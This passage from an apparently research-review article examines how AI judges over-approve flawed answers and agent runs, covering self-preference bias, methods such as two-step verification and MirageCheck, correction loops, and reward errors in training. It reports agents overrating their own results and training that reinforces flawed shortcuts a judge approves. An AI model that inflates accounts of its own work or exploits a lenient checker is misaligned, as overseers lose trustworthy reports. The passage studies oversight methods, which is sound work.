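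Newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it, and all eight models favoured their own. General leniency can't produce this result, because a judge can't rank every answer highly.

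However, the study has no independent measure of which answers were best. If a model's criteria for a good answer include discussing side effects, it will probably both write such answers and rank them highly. Showing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places, so the models did not favour an answer more when told it was theirs.

Authorship also made little difference in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026). A model gave similar pass rates when it judged its own answer immediately after writing it and when it acted as an outside judge that could see the generator's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning changed the pass rates significantly.

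### How much leniency is specific to a model's own work

In the medical audit, roughly a quarter of the false acceptance seems specific to a model's own work. Judges accepted 71% of their own errors on average. If 17.6 points of that rate arose because the errors were their own, similar models judging the same answers would still have accepted about 53%. The share specific to a model's own work was about a tenth in the controlled comparisons by Roytburg and colleagues and close to zero for the agents' trajectories, although each study measured something different. It is probably largest for questions with definite answers that the model consistently gets wrong, and smallest for trajectories.

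The remainder is due partly to a low threshold for approval, but also to false beliefs that several models share and errors convincing enough to fool most judges. A different model of similar ability can therefore avoid some of the wrongful approvals a self-check makes, but will probably repeat most of them. Andrade and colleagues conclude that a judge closer to the agent in ability, or stronger, reduces over-approval but does not eliminate it, and that using a different model or an ensemble of different models is not enough.

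## Tests of changed judging procedures, alone and in correction loops

Researchers have reduced over-approval more by changing what information the judge receives, when it receives it, or how many approvals a pass requires than by adding votes or switching to another model of similar ability. These changes usually also cause some correct work to be rejected, so a rise in TNR is hard to interpret without the TPR.

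### Describing success before seeing the run

Andrade and colleagues' method, Self-Grounded Verification, calls one model twice. In the first call, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes how people usually do such tasks. In the second, it receives this description and the full trajectory and gives a verdict in the ordinary way. In the deodorant case, the two-step judge rejected the run because the agent had never compared prices.

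On VisualWebArena, the method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's TNR from 47% to 71% and lowered its TPR from 90% to 84%. Per 100 runs, wrongful approvals fell from 28 to about 15 and wrongful rejections rose from 5 to about 8, so the share of approvals that were correct rose from 60% to 72%. On OSWorld, TNR rose from 63% to 81% and TPR fell from 97% to 92%. The method raised TNR for all 14 judge configurations, by 8 to 25 percentage points across the two benchmarks. The TNR of GPT-5, already the strictest judge, rose from 78% to 87%, and its TPR fell by only one point.

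This comparison on VisualWebArena shows that the gain depends on keeping the two steps separate. The values in the last two columns come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates.

| Procedure | TPR | TNR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 90% | 47% | 1.2 | −0.68 |
| Description and verdict in one response | 90% | 49% | 1.3 | −0.65 |
| Two calls, reusing the ordinary prompt | 85% | 67% | 1.5 | −0.30 |
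| Two calls, with a separate prompt for the description | 84% | 71% | 1.5 | −0.22 |

In the one-response version, the model wrote the same kind of description, but after seeing the whole trajectory. Andrade and colleagues report that such descriptions tend to match whatever the agent did. A model that has just seen an agent put the first search result in the cart is likely to describe shopping as searching and adding to the cart. This supports the theory that judges have relevant knowledge they don't use. The extra text alone can't explain the improvement, because the one-response judge also wrote it and gained only two points.

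On VisualWebArena, longer reasoning added little once the judge had an independent description. Thinking alone had brought TNR to 55%, and thinking combined with the two-step method reached 70%, no better than the two-step method alone. On OSWorld, the combination did help, with a TNR of 86%. A weaker model can write the description almost as well. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied it, the main judge's TNR was 69%.

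Several descriptions are slightly better than one. Three from the same model gave a TPR of 87% and a TNR of 70%, and three from different model families gave 82% and 76%. Both sets have a d′ of about 1.6, so they differ mostly in strictness.

The six-point fall in TPR probably overstates how much more correct work the judge rejects. Some of the newly rejected runs, such as the canvas print run, had passed only because the benchmark's script was lenient. But the method can't help when the judge misreads the screen. In one remaining failure, the agent miscounted the objects in an image and the judge made the same kind of mistake.

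### A stricter pass mark for the vote share

Repeated verdicts become more useful when the pass mark is not fixed at half the votes. Andrade and colleagues took eight verdicts on each of the 910 VisualWebArena trajectories and recorded the share that approved. They used 605 labelled trajectories to fit a curve that converts a vote share into an estimated probability of success (Platt scaling). They chose the pass mark that maximised Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, and tested it on the remaining trajectories.

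| Rule for eight verdicts | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93% | 40% | 65% |
| Fitted pass mark | 77% | 68% | 72% |

The verdicts are the same in both rows. The judge approved many failed runs in most of its samples, but it approved successful runs even more consistently, and a majority vote discards that difference. If a developer had only the majority verdicts and randomly changed approvals to rejections until TNR reached 68%, TPR would fall to about 50%. With the vote shares, TPR was 77% at the same TNR.

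The signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 1.2 in both rows, while the criterion moves from about −0.9 to −0.1. The fitted rule therefore applies a stricter threshold to the same evidence. It suits a developer who would accept about eight more wrongful rejections per 100 runs to avoid about fifteen wrongful approvals.

The rule for choosing the pass mark needs labelled runs, and Andrade and colleagues had unusually good ones. Their labels came from the repaired scripts, the fitting and test runs came from the same benchmark, and successes and failures were almost equally common in both. Two simpler ways of choosing the pass mark gave a TNR of only 56% or 57%, with a TPR of 85% or 86%. A developer with a new kind of task would have to label new runs or guess the pass mark.

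Asking the judge for its confidence helped less than sampling it repeatedly. Fitting a curve to confidence scores from single evaluations raised TNR only from 37% to 40%. Most of the scores were bunched at the top of the scale, and no pass mark can separate runs with identical scores.

The two-step method did better than the fitted vote share on the same test runs, with a TPR of 84% and a TNR of 71%, and it needed neither labels nor eight samples. Taking a majority vote of two-step verdicts lowered TNR to 67%, while fitting a pass mark to their vote share raised TNR to 78%, with a TPR of 79%. Sampling can therefore help even the two-step method if labelled runs are available to set the pass mark.

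### Testing a single visual distinction

The two-step method was less effective on medical images. Jin and colleagues applied it to the six models in their audit, and false acceptance fell from 71% to 59%. A general account of what to look for doesn't help much when the model misreads the scan each time.

Their own method, MirageCheck, rechecks only the answers that the judge has already accepted. It has three stages, all using the same model in fresh contexts:

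1. The model answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer. It then compares the two answers, this time without the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart. If one answer places a mass in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side the mass is on.
2. The model receives the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it sees.
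3. The model receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if that is the original answer.

The second answer never counts as a vote. It only determines what the model should look for.

Averaged over the models, MirageCheck cut false acceptance from 71% to 45%, but the published figures imply that acceptance of right answers also fell, from about 81% to 64%. It therefore removed about 37% of the wrongful acceptances and 21% of the deserved ones. Averages over the datasets, which should cover the same results, show larger falls, from 73% to 40% and from 84% to 62%. MirageCheck made the judges much stricter but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On both sets of averages, d′ rises by only about 0.2 and stays below 0.6, while the criterion moves almost to neutral.

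An earlier version of the test had a similar balance of benefit and harm. It rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that judges had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. Because the judges had accepted more wrong answers than right ones, the test caught 2,809 errors and lost 1,064 right answers. On work that is mostly correct, the same rates could reject more right answers than wrong ones.

Another test by Jin and colleagues shows why hiding the answers matters. They took 255 cases in which Phi-4 had accepted an answer but produced a different one in its later attempt, then swapped the two so that the new answer was the proposal. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 187 cases. In 68 of the 255 cases, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them. A majority vote would approve whichever of the two answers the system proposed.

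Extra information about an image helped the judges only when it settled the question. In a small experiment, five models judged claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. Their verdicts were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when they were told the coordinate that decided the matter, and 44% when they were told a true but irrelevant coordinate, such as the height for a question about left and right. In a separate test, marking or cropping the relevant region of a scan did not clearly change how well the models told right answers from wrong ones.

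MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, so the researchers compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts. Among the cases where every method returned a verdict, fewer than half of those sampled, the false acceptance rate was 56% with MirageCheck and 76% with the vote. The wrongful rejection rate was 25% with MirageCheck and 11% with the vote. The nine votes used a temperature of zero and were probably near copies of one another, which weakens the comparison.

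### Threshold shifts that nobody chose

A developer can also change a judge's strictness by accident. In the August 2026 experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, an earlier audit and repair made judges more lenient without a detectable gain in discrimination. The new task was identical, character for character, in every condition. To rule out an effect of length, other runs began with an exchange of similar length on a task unrelated to checking.

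Compared with that unrelated exchange, the earlier audit and repair reduced wrongful rejections in the three models by 4.0, 3.6 and 8.8 percentage points, from baselines of 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1%. TNR was 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than with no earlier exchange. The trade-off suited these judges because they objected too often, but the same shift would add wrongful approvals if a judge was already too lenient.

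Ministral-3-14B judged more leniently after an earlier audit that reported an error than after one that didn't, though one might expect finding an error to make a model more suspicious. It was the only model on which the researchers could test this cleanly. Allowing the models to reason reduced wrongful rejections overall, and the earlier audit still cut them by about a fifth. But one of two excluded Gemma models, whose verdicts barely responded to changes of framing, rejected slightly more correct solutions after an audit and repair.

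These shifts are small compared with those from the two-step method, but they are easy to miss. A system that checks and repairs many pieces of work in one long conversation unintentionally creates the same conditions. Starting each check in a fresh context avoids this.

### What leniency does to a correction loop

In a correction loop, the judge's verdict decides whether the generator tries again. Let p be the share of work that is correct before the check, f the chance that a rejected flawed piece comes back correct, and b the chance that a rejected correct piece comes back flawed. One round then changes the share of correct work by

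(1 − p) × TNR × f − p × (1 − TPR) × b.

The first term is the repairs and the second is the damage. A judge that approves everything does no damage and makes no repairs.

Andrade and colleagues tested this with agents on VisualWebArena. When the agent declared a task finished, the judge either accepted the result or sent written feedback, and the agent continued within a limit of 30 steps. The agent alone succeeded on 45% of tasks. An ordinary judge raised that to 46% and the two-step judge to 54%. These setups used 1.5 and 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. On OSWorld, where the judge checked progress every five steps, the success rate was 22% for the agent alone, 24% with the ordinary judge and 27% with the two-step judge.

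The two-step judge's wrong rejections did little damage. It rejected successful runs on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still finished correctly on most of these (6.6% of all tasks), often after checking something it had skipped. The other 0.8% ended in failure. In one of these failures, the task accepted either Ohio or Pennsylvania as the answer, but the judge demanded the cheaper of the two, and the agent ran out of steps while comparing them. On 10% of tasks, a justified rejection turned a failure into a success.

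The ordinary judge's low TNR doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the two judges. Out of every 100 tasks, the agent initially failed 55. At its measured TNR, the two-step judge would have rejected about 39 of those failed runs, so the agent repaired roughly a quarter of the rejected ones. The ordinary judge approved 30 of the failed runs and rejected 25. If the agent had repaired a quarter of those 25 as well, success should have risen by about six points instead of one. The failures that an ordinary judge notices may be harder to repair, because an agent that is completely lost is easier to spot than one that forgot to sort by price. The two-step judge's feedback may also be more useful because it is based on a description of the whole task.

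In a second kind of loop, the agent finishes the task, reflects on the verdict and starts over with its notes. With the benchmark's own script as the judge, three rounds raised success by up to 21 points. The two-step judge raised it by up to 10.4 points, while the gains with the ordinary judge soon stopped.

In a simulated robot task that required hanging a tool on a stand, an ordinary judge lowered full success from 24% to 16%, and the two-step judge raised it to 32%. With 50 attempts per condition, those rates are 12, 8 and 16 successes, and chance could easily explain the differences.

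### Repeated checks as repeated chances to pass

A loop that stops at the first approval gives flawed work another chance to pass in every round. If the generator never fixes the flaw and each check is independent, the chance of passing within five checks is 1 − TNR⁵. That is 98% for a judge with a TNR of 47%, 82% at 71% and 41% at 90%. In systems that require every check to approve a proof, such as the one Shao and colleagues built, extra checks make a flawed proof less likely to pass.

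Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop on medical questions, with the same model answering and judging. Across five datasets, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the judge, while the loop corrected 1.5% to 5.9%. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The prompt for a new attempt asked for a "corrected answer" even if the judge had approved the last one, which may have led models to abandon some right answers.

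With MirageCheck as the judge, accuracy stayed at 41.3%. The share of initially wrong answers that received at least one wrongful acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. The stricter judge prevented the loop from doing harm but hardly improved the answers, because rejecting a wrong reading of a scan doesn't give the model the right one. Results varied by model. MedGemma, which had the largest own-error excess, received more wrongful acceptances with MirageCheck on three of the five datasets.

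Adding checks and votes can make a correction loop less accurate. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes an agent that turns questions about road crashes into database queries. Of 297 queries that ran, 242 were correct, and the judge accepted 60% of the 55 incorrect ones. A loop using this judge repaired two answers and broke two. When the researchers added rule checks and a vote among five candidates, the system repaired six answers and broke 23, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.0%. A version whose judge could check against reference knowledge repaired eight answers and broke one, reaching 83.0% accuracy.

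The number of rounds also matters, because the easiest repairs come first, while later rounds can still damage correct work. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) treats stopping as a separate decision in loops where both the judge and the repairer make mistakes, and shows that accuracy can peak partway through and then decline.

A simple example produces such a peak. Suppose 50 of 100 pieces start out correct, and each round of the loop breaks 5% of those still intact. Of the 50 flawed pieces, 30 each have a 50% chance of being repaired per round, and 20 cannot be repaired. Assume that repaired work stays correct and broken work stays broken. The number of correct pieces rises from 50 to 69 after three rounds, then falls to 60 after ten.

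Letting approved answers leave the loop protects them from later damage, but the answers that remain are harder to judge. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) studied such a loop, in which the model finds the faulty step in its reasoning and tries again from there. The judge became steadily worse at recognising the correct answers that remained. Selection would produce this decline, since any correct answer still in the loop is one that the judge has just rejected or the model has just rewritten. The loop still fixed more answers than it broke.

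The largest gain comes from a system that can use a solver's output, which is more reliable evidence than a judge's opinion. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translate reasoning problems into logic programs that a solver can run. Allowing revisions raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. An error message or impossible result from the solver gives the model new evidence of a mistake, even if the model would not have noticed it unaided.

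### How AI companies check their own models' work

AI companies already use such arrangements. Anthropic has described a system for building applications in which one agent writes the software and another evaluates it against written criteria. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company introduced the evaluator because agents often overrated their own results, particularly on subjective work such as design. The company used worked examples with scores to set the evaluator's standard. The evaluator also opens the live pages and tries the interface, so it can find faults that would not be apparent from the code or from the first agent's account of its work.

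Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic, calls separating the two roles "a strong lever". His account doesn't show whether the separation itself helps, because the evaluator also has criteria, examples and access to the running application. The experiments on models' own errors and on self-grounding suggest that those additions matter more than the separation.

OpenAI uses automated code review because coding agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer examines every proposed code change inside the company, and that the same model both writes and reviews code. A reviewer that could see the whole repository did much better than one that saw only the changed lines.

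OpenAI deliberately set a lenient threshold for its code reviewer, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a software vendor's summary. The company favoured precision over recall, accepting some missed bugs to avoid many false alarms, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that often objects without cause. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure measures how useful the comments are, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, so it can't reveal over-approval.

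CriticGPT, an earlier system that OpenAI introduced in 2024, wrote critiques of code, and a trained reward model scored them. OpenAI could use extra compute to search through more candidate critiques, which let it produce longer, more thorough ones and choose how aggressively the system looked for problems. At more aggressive settings, the system found more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist.

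### Training on a judge's verdicts

Reinforcement learning is a correction loop on a larger scale, in which the judge's verdicts serve as rewards that change the model itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the checkers that supply these rewards, which include fixed rules and unit tests as well as AI judges. Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On the MATH-500 problems, one AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

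A common training method samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If approval earns 1 point and rejection 0, a correct response earns TPR on average and a flawed one earns 1 − TNR. The difference is

J = TPR + TNR − 1,

the same quantity that Andrade and colleagues used to choose a pass mark. If errors are random, J determines the strength of the training signal. It is 0.37 for the ordinary Gemini judge on VisualWebArena and 0.55 for the two-step judge. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns the wrong lesson.

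J gives both kinds of error equal weight, but they don't affect training equally, since a wrongful rejection withholds a reward from good work while a wrongful approval reinforces bad work. In one of the reviewed studies, a model trained on code with accurate rewards scored 20.8. With J lowered to 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful approvals.

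Training can tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so consistent approval of one kind of flawed work does the most harm if the model can learn to produce it.

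This limits how much voting can help training. A training run already averages over many verdicts, so random errors largely cancel without extra votes. But if a judge always approves purchases made without comparing prices, it will reward that shortcut even with nine votes instead of one. The two-step method targets this kind of consistent error, though Andrade and colleagues didn't use it to train a model.

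A judge's accuracy only roughly predicts how training will turn out. In one study, judges at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than it started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, however, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate one added only 0.8 points. Accuracy can also decline during training. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, but a strong judge showed no such trend.

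Some methods use no judge and instead reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. This can work well at first. In one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly received no reward. Over longer runs on large training sets, the model's answers become more alike, including the wrong ones. In one such run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the rewards themselves kept rising.

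A small amount of outside checking prevented much of this damage. Correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random. In another study, a program that checks formal proofs tested the majority answer before the model received a reward, and the results nearly matched training on correct answers (an average of 35.40 against 35.56 for one model). Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agents that carry out long tasks, where over-approval by judges is best documented.
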